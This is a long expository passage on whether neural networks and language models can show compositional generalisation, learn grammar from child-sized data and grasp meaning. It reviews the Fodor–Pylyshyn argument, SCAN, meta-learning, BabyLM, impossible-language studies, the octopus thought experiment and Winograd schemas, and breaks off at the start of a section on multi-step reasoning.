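People may learn from less data than networks do partly because they reuse what they know in new combinations. An English speaker who learns a made-up adjective, "daxy", immediately understands "he is very daxy" and "you are not daxy". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, suggested that networks need so many examples partly because they cannot do this. Pessimists had been making a similar complaint since the 1980s, originally in a dispute about the human mind.

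### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

The dispute involves three related properties:

- Compositionality is a property of a language, or of any other code. The meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on their arrangement. "John", "loves" and "Mary" mean the same in "John loves Mary" as in "Mary loves John", and only the order shows who loves whom. Idioms are exceptions: knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does not help anyone understand "the man kicked the bucket".
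- Systematicity is a property of whoever uses the language. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".
- Productivity is the ability to understand or produce an unlimited number of sentences, including longer ones than any encountered before. "John loves Mary" can grow into "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", then "Ann doubts that Bill thinks that John loves Mary", and so on.

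A system that could handle only three-word sentences might be perfectly systematic but would not be productive. Experiments need to test systematicity and productivity separately, because a network that fails on long sentences may still recombine words correctly in short ones.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the theory that the mind is a neural network. Their argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* has four main premises, simplified here from a reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*:

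1. Thought is systematic, and this is a psychological law, not an accident.
2. A theory of the mind must explain why the law holds.
3. The only explanation is that thoughts consist of symbols, which the mind can rearrange as a speaker rearranges words.
4. A neural network either implements such a symbol system or leaves systematicity unexplained.

They concluded that neural networks cannot replace symbol systems as a theory of thinking. At best, networks describe how the brain implements one.

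To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of most animals. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can presumably also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

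Symbols would explain why human thought lacks these gaps. If the thought that John loves the girl is a mental sentence made of three symbols in a fixed pattern, the thought that the girl loves John needs the same symbols and pattern, so a mind that can form one can form the other. A network might instead have one unit for "John as the one who loves" and an unrelated unit for "John as the one somebody loves". It could then acquire the first without the second, so being a network does not in itself explain why human minds lack such gaps.

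### Objections to the premises

Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, think the first premise exaggerates how systematic people are, and there is experimental evidence of limits. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, taught 25 people a small invented language and asked them to interpret new phrases. Only 80.7% of the answers followed the rules exactly, although the examples stayed on the screen throughout. Many errors had a pattern. For instance, people often translated each word into exactly one symbol, even when the word was an instruction to repeat something.

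Productivity has limits too. Few people can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it is grammatical. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed such failures to limited memory and attention, and pointed out that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. This defence is reasonable, and the experiment with the invented language found no one who understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The premise seems to hold for simple sentences in one's own language, but seems doubtful as a strict law about all thinking.

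The second premise matters more to psychology than to engineering. A network that reliably recombined words would have the skill, even if the same design could have failed to learn it with different training.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's objection to the third premise, which is that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. A designer could write a symbolic grammar in which "John" may appear only before the verb. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) accept that such grammars are possible but reply that these grammars need an extra rule, so the systematic grammar is simpler. The reply is fair, but it makes systematicity depend on a bias towards simple rules, which a network might also have. Other philosophers explain systematicity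 by evolution, since survival depends on tracking objects whose properties change. If natural selection could make minds systematic, training might do the same for networks.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky rejected the fourth premise. In his scheme, a network multiplies the activity pattern for each word by a pattern for its role in the sentence, and adds up the results. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" then have different representations made from the same word and role patterns, which further computation can extract. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that these patterns, unlike words in a sentence, are not literally present in the sum, and so cannot explain systematic thinking the way symbols do. David Chalmers and others answered that networks can still perform operations that depend on the sum's structure. The philosopher Murat Aydede thinks such a network may count as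 a symbol system, in which case much of the disagreement is about what "symbol" means.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can implement symbol systems, so they never denied that a network could behave systematically. Their argument therefore gives a reason to expect that networks will not be systematic by default, but it cannot show that deep learning lacks the skill. Experiments can test whether the expectation is right.

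### The SCAN test

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built the best-known test of this kind. SCAN consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. It uses only 13 words and six actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" translates to LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where LTURN means "turn left".

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which dominated machine translation at the time. These networks process a command word by word and then output the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs and trained each about five times from different starting weights, using only SCAN commands. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways, called splits.

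| Split | Example from training | Example from the test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | "jump right twice after walk around right thrice" | "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" | 99.8% |
| Length | "jump around left twice" (16 actions) | "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" (25 actions) | 20.8% |
| Jump | "jump"; "run"; "run twice" | "jump twice" | 1.2% |

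In the random split, the networks trained on 80% of the commands and had to translate the rest. Every test command was new as a whole, but its parts had occurred many times in other commands. One network still reached about 93% accuracy after seeing only 4% of the commands.

The length split put every command with up to 22 actions in the training set and those with 24 to 48 actions in the test set. Some failures came from stopping too early. When the experimenters forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. The split also tests more than length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase such as "walk around left thrice". That phrase takes 24 actions by itself, so no such phrase appeared in training.

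The jump split is closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples. The training data contained "jump" only on its own, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. The networks learned to translate "jump" but failed on almost every command that combined it with other words. When Lake and Baroni held back "turn left" in the same way, the best network reached 90.3% accuracy. The action LTURN also occurs in the translations of commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen how it fits into longer sequences.

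Even that success was uneven. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the longer command would almost certainly understand the shorter one.

The jump split may be unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. As in Marcus's copying task, the data fit more than one rule. Lake and Baroni therefore added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. With eight different commands added, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The networks could learn how "jump" combines with other words, but they needed dozens of examples where a person would probably need none. A follow-up by Loula and colleagues, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), used words that the networks had already seen in many combinations. The networks generalised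 considerably better, but still failed when they had to extract a rule from the examples.

### Prompting a model to work in parts

Five years later, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues nearly solved SCAN without training a network on it (*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022). They prompted code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, with eight examples of how to break a command into parts and 14 examples of how to translate commands.

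One example breaks "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". Given a new command, the model first lists its parts in the same way. It then translates them in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next part, so each step is small.

On the length split, this method scored 99.7%. The same model scored 16.2% when it was given the 14 translation examples but did not break the problem into parts, even though those examples included written reasoning. The low score therefore reflected how the model had to answer, not a fixed limit of the network. The 13 remaining errors were slips in applying the rules. For example, the model had to repeat a four-step turn three times but wrote nine steps instead of 12.

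Zhou and colleagues gave the model the compositional method, with examples chosen to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. An ordinary script also expanded the model's shorthand, in which "LOOK" * 2 stands for two LOOK actions. A pessimist can object to this help, but the model still applied the method to thousands of commands longer than its examples. Recurrent networks could not do this after training on almost 17,000 commands.

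The result is weaker evidence about learning new words. GPT-3 had been trained on a huge amount of English, surely including phrases like "jump twice", before it was tested on SCAN. The word "jump" was therefore already familiar to GPT-3, though it had been new to the recurrent networks.

### Training a network to combine

In 2017 Lake and Baroni suggested that networks might become systematic by practising on many small learning problems. Their 2023 study tested this idea with a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It had about 1.4 million weights and no added mechanism for handling symbols.

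Training consisted of 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. Four words stood for colours, and three others were instructions for repeating or rearranging them. The network received 14 worked examples and had to interpret new phrases in the same language. Memorising the meanings did not help, because they changed from one episode to the next. The network could reduce its error only through meta-learning, or learning to learn, which here meant getting better at inferring meanings from the examples and combining them.

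Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on the invented language they had taught to people. In one version, "dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The word "fep" tripled the colour before it, so "dax fep" was red red red. "Kiki" swapped what stood on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" was blue red. Harder phrases combined several instructions.

The network's answers were correct 82.4% of the time, against 80.7% for people. For answers longer than any in the examples, it scored 77.8% and people 72.5%. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni deliberately trained the network on human-like errors, in roughly the proportions that people made them. The best of ten trained networks made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer.

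Meta-learning also solved SCAN's jump split. A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the test commands wrong, while one trained with shuffled word meanings got 0.22% wrong. On the length split, however, the meta-trained transformer got every command wrong.

These results refute the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to recombine words systematically. The method is still deep learning, since meta-learning changes what the network practises on but not its design or its use of gradient descent. But Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the network does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it has not practised. A pessimist can reasonably say that they trained the network in one form of recombination, and that people do not need 100,000 practice languages before they can learn a new one. Lake and Baroni replied that children may also improve at combining words through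 years of practice, though not by this exact procedure.

### Correct parts, wrong whole

Two groups re-examined the 2023 network in 2026 and found gaps even in what it had practised. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the invented language and the examples but replaced the hardest test phrase with 100 others, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the colour it had seen only in isolation was green and 16% when that colour was yellow, although the colour should make no difference.

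The network was also limited to the range of rules in its training. It could learn a word that meant "repeat two times" or "repeat eight times", but not "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without rules that gave outputs of length four, it could not reliably learn such rules afterwards, although it had been trained on rules with shorter and longer outputs.

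In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of the network, which scored 95.2% on the original benchmark. They noticed that three quarters of the training questions used at most one instruction, so they tested combinations of instructions. One new word reversed the order of the phrases on either side of it, and another kept the order. The network answered every question with three reversals correctly. But when the researchers replaced the middle reversal with a "keep", it got none right, and usually answered as if all three were reversals. In a matching test with the pattern keep, reverse, keep, it got 2.6% right.

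The network could still do each part. When Willkomm and colleagues asked it separately for the inner part of each phrase, and for the outer part with the inner one already worked out, it got both right in 98.8% of cases in one test and 100% in the other. The phrases were no longer than those in training, and the examples showed both rules and both ways of combining them in pairs. This is the clearest evidence that the network had not learned to apply rules in general.

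By the same figures, the network would have been right about 99% of the time if it had solved the inner part, written down the result and then solved the outer part. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 do essentially this, and reasoning models often work in a similar way without being told to. The network therefore fails at combining rules in a single step. Nobody yet knows how people would do on these questions, so the failure doesn't show that the network is less systematic than a person would be under the same conditions.

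### Larger models

Results from a 1.4-million-weight network that has learned only colour languages are weak evidence about models many thousands of times larger. Willkomm and colleagues found that doubling the width of their network raised its benchmark score by only about two percentage points, but they kept the training data the same. They think large language models may have similar weaknesses, which the variety of their training text could hide.

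The coverage principle, which Willkomm and colleagues summarise, predicts such weaknesses. It holds that transformers combine parts mainly by substitution. If two fragments have played the same role in the same contexts during training, the network can use one in place of the other. The training data must therefore cover enough of the relevant contexts, and the amount needed grows with the number of parts in the combination. A related experiment with visual puzzles fits this prediction. When the experimenters removed two-step combinations from the practice problems, accuracy on three-step problems fell from 87% to 21%.

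If the principle is right, more data will keep extending the range of combinations that a model can handle in one step, but that range will always be limited. The theory applies only to a single step, however, and a model that writes out intermediate results can replace one difficult combination with several easy ones.

Large models have had mixed results on direct tests. In 2023, GPT-4, now several generations old, scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's colour-language task, despite being trained on far more language than any person encounters. The systems that passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 had to combine several hidden rules in one puzzle, but they worked through many intermediate steps, so their success is little evidence of whether they can combine rules in a single step.

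*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites evidence of another weakness, which is that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that "B is A". For instance, a model might learn from its training text who wrote a certain book, but be unable to name the book when asked what that person wrote. This is very close to the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought no human mind could have. People do sometimes find it harder to recall a fact in one direction than in the other, but someone who has understood the sentence can work out the reverse. Writing out intermediate steps helps the model less here, because it must recall the fact before it can reverse it.

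## Grammar and meaning in language

The claim that deep learning lacks language can refer to any of three skills: producing grammatical sentences and telling them from ungrammatical ones, learning grammar from as little language as a child hears, and understanding what sentences mean. A model can have one of these skills without another. For example, it might write flawless English only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, or without understanding what it writes.

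### Producing and judging sentences

Phrases in a sentence can contain other phrases. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", the subject of "set" is "the teenager", although "the Atlantic" comes right before the verb. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, argued that neural networks had no natural way to represent this hierarchy and expected them to use poor substitutes, such as a word's position in the sequence.

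Researchers test this with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical point:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the product of these is the probability of the sentence:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, and guessing would score 50%. Both sentences begin with "The keys to the cabinet", so the result depends mainly on whether "are" or "is" is more probable next. A model that went by the nearest noun, "cabinet", would give "is" the higher probability and fail.

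The most widely used collection, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, give the human baseline as roughly 90% for individuals and 96% when the judges' answers are pooled. Large models now do well even on constructions chosen for their difficulty. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, found that GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on all nine kinds of pair they tested.

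Linguists disagree about what such scores mean. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatical. The models were much less accurate than people, tended to answer "yes", and changed their answers when asked again. Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 that direct questions underestimate the models' abilities, as in the earlier experiment on subject-verb agreement. They instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the sentences in minimal pairs built from the same constructions, and the models did well.

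But minimal pairs may be too easy a test. Bazin and colleagues report an objection by Evelina Leivada and colleagues that people can judge a sentence without seeing the other one in the pair. A model's probabilities can't be used to judge a sentence on its own, because they depend heavily on meaning. Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but bizarre, so a model may give it a lower probability than a clumsy sentence about an everyday subject. To isolate grammar, the sentences being compared must have nearly the same meaning.

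A harder test is whether a model can analyse a sentence as a linguist would. Gašper Beguš and colleagues tested this in *Large Linguistic Models* (2025) with sentences such as "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology". OpenAI's reasoning model o1 identified the clause inside the clause, and did far better than the older models in the study. Elliot Murphy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion that year. One of their questions defined "glart" as both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical.

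Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, replied that even they, as professional linguists, were unsure how to answer the question. When they gave it to Claude Opus 4.6, the model gave the intended answer and added a sensible caveat about verbs whose subject and object swap roles between languages. They admit that the question was among the strangest in the set, and a single prompt proves little. Analysing grammar is also a separate skill from using it, since most people speak their language well but could not diagram a sentence of it.

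Marcus was right that nothing in a standard network's design represents a sentence as a tree, but networks evidently learn to do so from text. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments that found hierarchical structure in language models' internal activity, and others in which altering this activity changed the output. They concede that the structures are sometimes wrong and do not always generalise as a person's would. Still, a model that almost always writes grammatical sentences, including new ones, has the skill by any practical standard.

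### The argument that children hear too little

Chomsky's deeper objection is about how a learner acquires grammar from limited evidence. English speakers turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" Two rules could explain this: move the first "is" to the front, or move the "is" of the main clause. Both give the same result for every simple sentence, but they differ on "The man who is tall is happy", where the first rule gives "Is the man who tall is happy?" and the second gives the correct "Is the man who is tall happy?" Sentences that show which rule is right make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children, according to an estimate that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues cite. Yet children consistently use the right rule from the age of about four and a half.

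This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and it runs in five steps:

1. A child has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is compatible with several of them.
3. Children reliably settle on the right one all the same.
4. A general-purpose learning method would have no reason to do so.
5. Children must therefore have built-in biases that are specific to language.

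As in Marcus's copying task, the learner needs some inductive bias to choose between the rules. The fourth step is the doubtful one, because a general-purpose bias, such as a preference for simple explanations, might also select the right grammar. The child may also have indirect evidence from other constructions, which show that "the man who is tall" behaves as a unit. A learner who has noticed this has a reason to keep the phrase whole in questions.

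Researchers can test the fourth step with neural networks, since nobody builds grammar into them. Early results favoured Chomsky, because recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the first-word rule. But Futrell and Mahowald report that in a later experiment with the same training sentences, networks trained as ordinary language models learned the hierarchical rule.

### BabyLM: learning from a child's share of words

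Commercial language models can't test the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because they train on far more language than a child encounters. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child is exposed to two to seven million words a year, and to under 100 million by the age of 13. Models such as Llama 2 trained on trillions of words. One trillion words is 20,000 times the roughly 50 million that a five-year-old has heard.

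The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, removes this advantage. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, from sources such as children's books, film subtitles and recorded conversation. Among the entries that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the best BLiMP scores were 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. These scores are high for so little text, but still below the standard for one person.

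The comparison favours the models in one respect, because a BabyLM model usually goes through its training text several times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Since 2025 the organisers have limited the total number of words a model sees in training, including repeats, to ten times the word limit (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). In other respects the models are at a disadvantage, because they get no tone of voice, no surroundings and nobody to talk to. Sight cannot be essential to learning language, though, since blind children also learn to speak.

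BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, but Chomsky's argument is about rare ones. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on child-like text and tested them on four constructions from the debate. The table gives the percentage of minimal pairs in which the transformers assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability, next to results from older studies of children.

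| Ungrammatical example | 10M words | 50M words | 100M words | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | 55.0 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 38 below about 4½ years, 80 above |
| "The boy said the girl likes himself" | 53.4 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 57.5 at 4, 89.4 at 6 |
| "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 67.9 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 67 at 3, 78 at 4 |
| "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 64.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 | – |

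The children had to act out or produce sentences, so only the trends are comparable. Children improve quickly on questions between the ages of three and six. The models did barely better than guessing on them, and adding more training text did not help within the range tested. GPT-2, an older model of the same type, reached 78.7% after training on 40 gigabytes of text. Deep learning can therefore learn the rule, but from much more data than a child needs.

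The same study also weakens Chomsky's position. In one version, the experimenters deleted every sentence that directly showed the right rule for any of the four constructions. After training on 10 million words of the remaining text, the transformers still scored above chance on all four, though only barely on two. Even a learner without built-in grammar can evidently learn something about rare constructions from indirect evidence.

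Yang, Bisazza and colleagues then tried to supply the missing bias. They trained some networks on nested brackets before English, guided others with the tree structure of each sentence, and limited the memory of others early in training, as a child's is limited. These aids, especially the guidance from sentence structure, raised scores on general grammar tests but did not consistently help with the four disputed constructions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that such models have neither refuted the argument from limited data nor shown that innate grammar is necessary. That seems right, because a model that succeeded with a child's data would refute step four, but a failure might only mean that nobody has yet found the right general-purpose learner.

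### Impossible languages

If children have a built-in bias towards human grammar, there should be languages they could never learn naturally. Linguists' usual examples are languages whose rules count words, such as one that puts a marker for "not" after the third word of every sentence. No known language works like this. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in 2023 that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If a model learns anything equally well, they argued, its success with English is not evidence of how people learn.

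To test the charge, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, rewrote the BabyLM text in about a dozen ways and trained a new copy of GPT-2 on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words, either at random or in a fixed order that depended on the length of the sentence. In others they reversed all or part of each sentence, or moved the marker for singular or plural to four words after the verb.

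They measured learning by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about each next word in new text. For a text of n words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity in every comparison. Random shuffles were the hardest to predict, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences. Reversed text was only slightly harder than ordinary English, and the counting rules made even less difference. But a closer test showed that the networks predicted the marker best when it directly followed the verb.

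Kallini and colleagues traced this to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. Human languages have this property. Networks that predict the next word can use links between nearby words more easily than distant ones, a bias that is useful for language but not specific to it.

The finding has not held up well in other languages. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, repeated the experiment in 12 languages. Apart from Italian, each real language was easier to predict than all its altered versions throughout training. But some altered versions of English were easier than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic, so perplexity does not cleanly separate possible from impossible languages. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, made 54 comparisons in nine languages, and the real language was easier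 to predict in only 28, about what chance would give. They divided the text into words differently and changed some training settings, but they argue that a real bias should survive such changes.

Larger models show even less of a gap. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained models of several sizes on the altered English and calculated how much higher the perplexity was than for normal text:

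| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Marker four words after the verb | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |

However, the two larger models had already learned English, so they may have been decoding the altered text rather than learning a new language. A person could do the same with reversed sentences after some practice.

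Other critics object to the design of these experiments. Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025 that the "natural" marker in Kallini and colleagues' test, which comes right after the verb, also fits a rule that counts words from the verb, with the count set to zero. The test therefore didn't compare a counting rule with a hierarchical one. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) argues that the altered languages that were hard for models to learn were merely more complex, or random. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) argues that any ranking of impossible languages is arbitrary because linguists have no solid theory of which languages are impossible.

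It is also uncertain whether humans can learn languages that break the supposed laws of grammar. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers taught Berber and Epun, an invented language that broke these laws, to Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages. Neither he nor the comparison groups could learn Epun's rules that ignored sentence structure. But in a 2003 study that Futrell and Mahowald cite, adults learned an "impossible" Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian.

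On balance, Chomsky's charge is too strong for random shuffles and roughly right for reversal and counting. It bears on whether language models are good theories of the human mind, but a system that already handles English isn't defective because it can learn additional languages. The charge matters here only because a learner with weak expectations about grammar needs more data to find the right one, which may be part of why models need so much text. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to strengthen those expectations by setting a network's starting weights, which made natural language easier to learn relative to impossible variants.

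### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller accepted that language models could write fluently. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) they argued that models trained only on text cannot learn what any of it means. The argument has four premises:

1. Form is the observable side of language, such as sounds or letters.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. On their account this is the speaker's communicative intent, what the speaker wants to get across.
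3. The training data of a language model consist of form alone.
4. Nobody can learn a relation between two things from examples of only one of them.

To support the fourth premise, they imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

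The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus can send back something like "Great job!", but it cannot build the device or suggest an improvement, because it does not know what ropes and coconuts are. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful reply. If A was satisfied with the earlier replies, it was because A had supplied their meaning.

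The octopus story has proved a poor forecast of how language models behave. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, whose answers were useless, but current chatbots offer sensible advice in such cases. A defender of the story can rightly say that the models' training text contains plenty about bears and sticks, while the octopus had overheard only two people. But this defence concedes that enough text can teach a system to give useful answers about things it has never encountered. The defender can still claim that such answers fall short of understanding.

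### Three replies

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the second premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They defend an old idea from philosophy, that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its role among other concepts. Understanding "aunt" is mostly knowing how it relates to "sister", "parent" and "child", which doesn't require having met an aunt. Words such as "justice" or "zero" have no object to point at. On this view, one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to determine whether it understands meaning, and cannot settle the question by looking at its training data.

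In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe how a network might represent the roles of words. It represents each word by a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists, so whatever the network learns about Tuesday largely carries over to Thursday. A critic can answer that roles alone don't connect words to what they refer to. A system might represent every relation among the colour words and still be unable to pick out a red apple. This objection is convincing for "red" but much less so for "aunt" or "zero".

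Another reply targets the fourth premise. People write about the world, so the patterns in their text partly reflect it. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested this in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They fed place names to Llama 2 models, recorded the internal activity, and fitted a simple formula that turned it into latitude and longitude. The formula also worked fairly well for places left out of the fitting. The models had learned from text alone roughly where places lie relative to one another. This shows that one side of a relation can reveal much of the structure of the other, which the octopus story makes hard to see. It does not show that the models can connect their internal map to real places, because the researchers had to supply real coordinates to read it.

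The simplest reply is that the third premise no longer describes leading models. Many of them train on images as well as text, and can pick out the red apple in a photograph. RT-2 (2023), a model built by Anthony Brohan and colleagues, also learned from recordings of robot movements. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it chose a rock. Reinforcement learning on programs also connects text to something outside it, because the model's reward depends on what the code does when it runs. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained on form, and they accepted that other data could supply what form lacks. Their argument therefore gives no reason to think that deep learning as such cannot grasp meaning.

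### The fall of the Winograd schemas

If understanding affects behaviour, a good test should detect it. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed one, based on an example by Terry Winograd. Each Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small". The system has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, although the grammar is identical. Levesque thought that a system would need to know how objects fit into containers, and he chose examples that it could not solve by searching for words that often occur together.

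At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% right, little better than guessing. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le tried something close to the minimal-pair method. They replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", chose the sentence that a language model rated more probable, and scored 63.7%. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues passed 90%, close to the human level, with a larger network trained further on tens of thousands of similar problems.

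Trinh and Le took even their modest score as a sign that language models had a good grasp of common sense. Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected instead that the networks were exploiting accidental clues in the wording. They published a new set, WinoGrande, with many such clues filtered out, and the networks' scores dropped well below the human 94%. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the challenge, reviewed its history with Marcus and others in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). They accepted that machines had passed the test but denied that this demonstrated common sense.

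In 2019 the sceptics had the better case, since the winning network could do little besides such puzzles. Their case is weaker now. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023 without special training for it, and later models follow long instructions to write software that does what the user wanted. Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering the speaker's intent, and these models do that often enough for people to rely on them. Someone may still hold that real understanding requires conscious experience, but no test of behaviour could reveal understanding in that sense, and a system would not fail any task for lack of it.

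### The skill that is still missing

Of the three skills, learning grammar from as little language as a child hears is the one that deep learning still plausibly lacks. Children learn a first language from tens of millions of words, and nobody has yet trained a network to do the same. A model that already knows some languages, however, can learn another from very little. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. It learned to translate about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that, in such experiments, most of the benefit came from the translated sentences and little from the explanations of grammar.

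## Reasoning in several steps and about causes

Reasoning means reaching a conclusion through steps that each follow from earlier ones. In mathematics a step must follow with certainty, while in medicine it may only make the next claim more probable. Someone who works out 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 to get 408 is reasoning, while someone who remembers the answer is recalling a fact. A doctor who recognises measles at a glance is matching the rash to earlier cases in one step, which is neither reasoning nor recalling a fact.

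Pessimists suspect that language models mostly recall and recognise, and that their chains of thought only imitate the reasoning in their training text. A correct answer cannot settle this, but researchers can sometimes examine the model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore reached its answer at least partly by identifying the state as an intermediate step, not only by recalling a stored link between Dallas and Austin.

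Both steps took place in a single pass through the network's layers. Only a limited number of steps fit into one pass, and computer scientists have worked out some consequences of this limit.

### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next word. It processes all parts of the input in parallel, so a longer input gets more computation but no more sequential steps.

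Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. The input is a list of swaps, and the question is where the ball ends up. If the list is "1 and 2, 2 and 5, 1 and 2", the ball moves to position 2, then to position 5, and the last swap does not affect it. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately must compute the final position from the whole list within its fixed number of layers.

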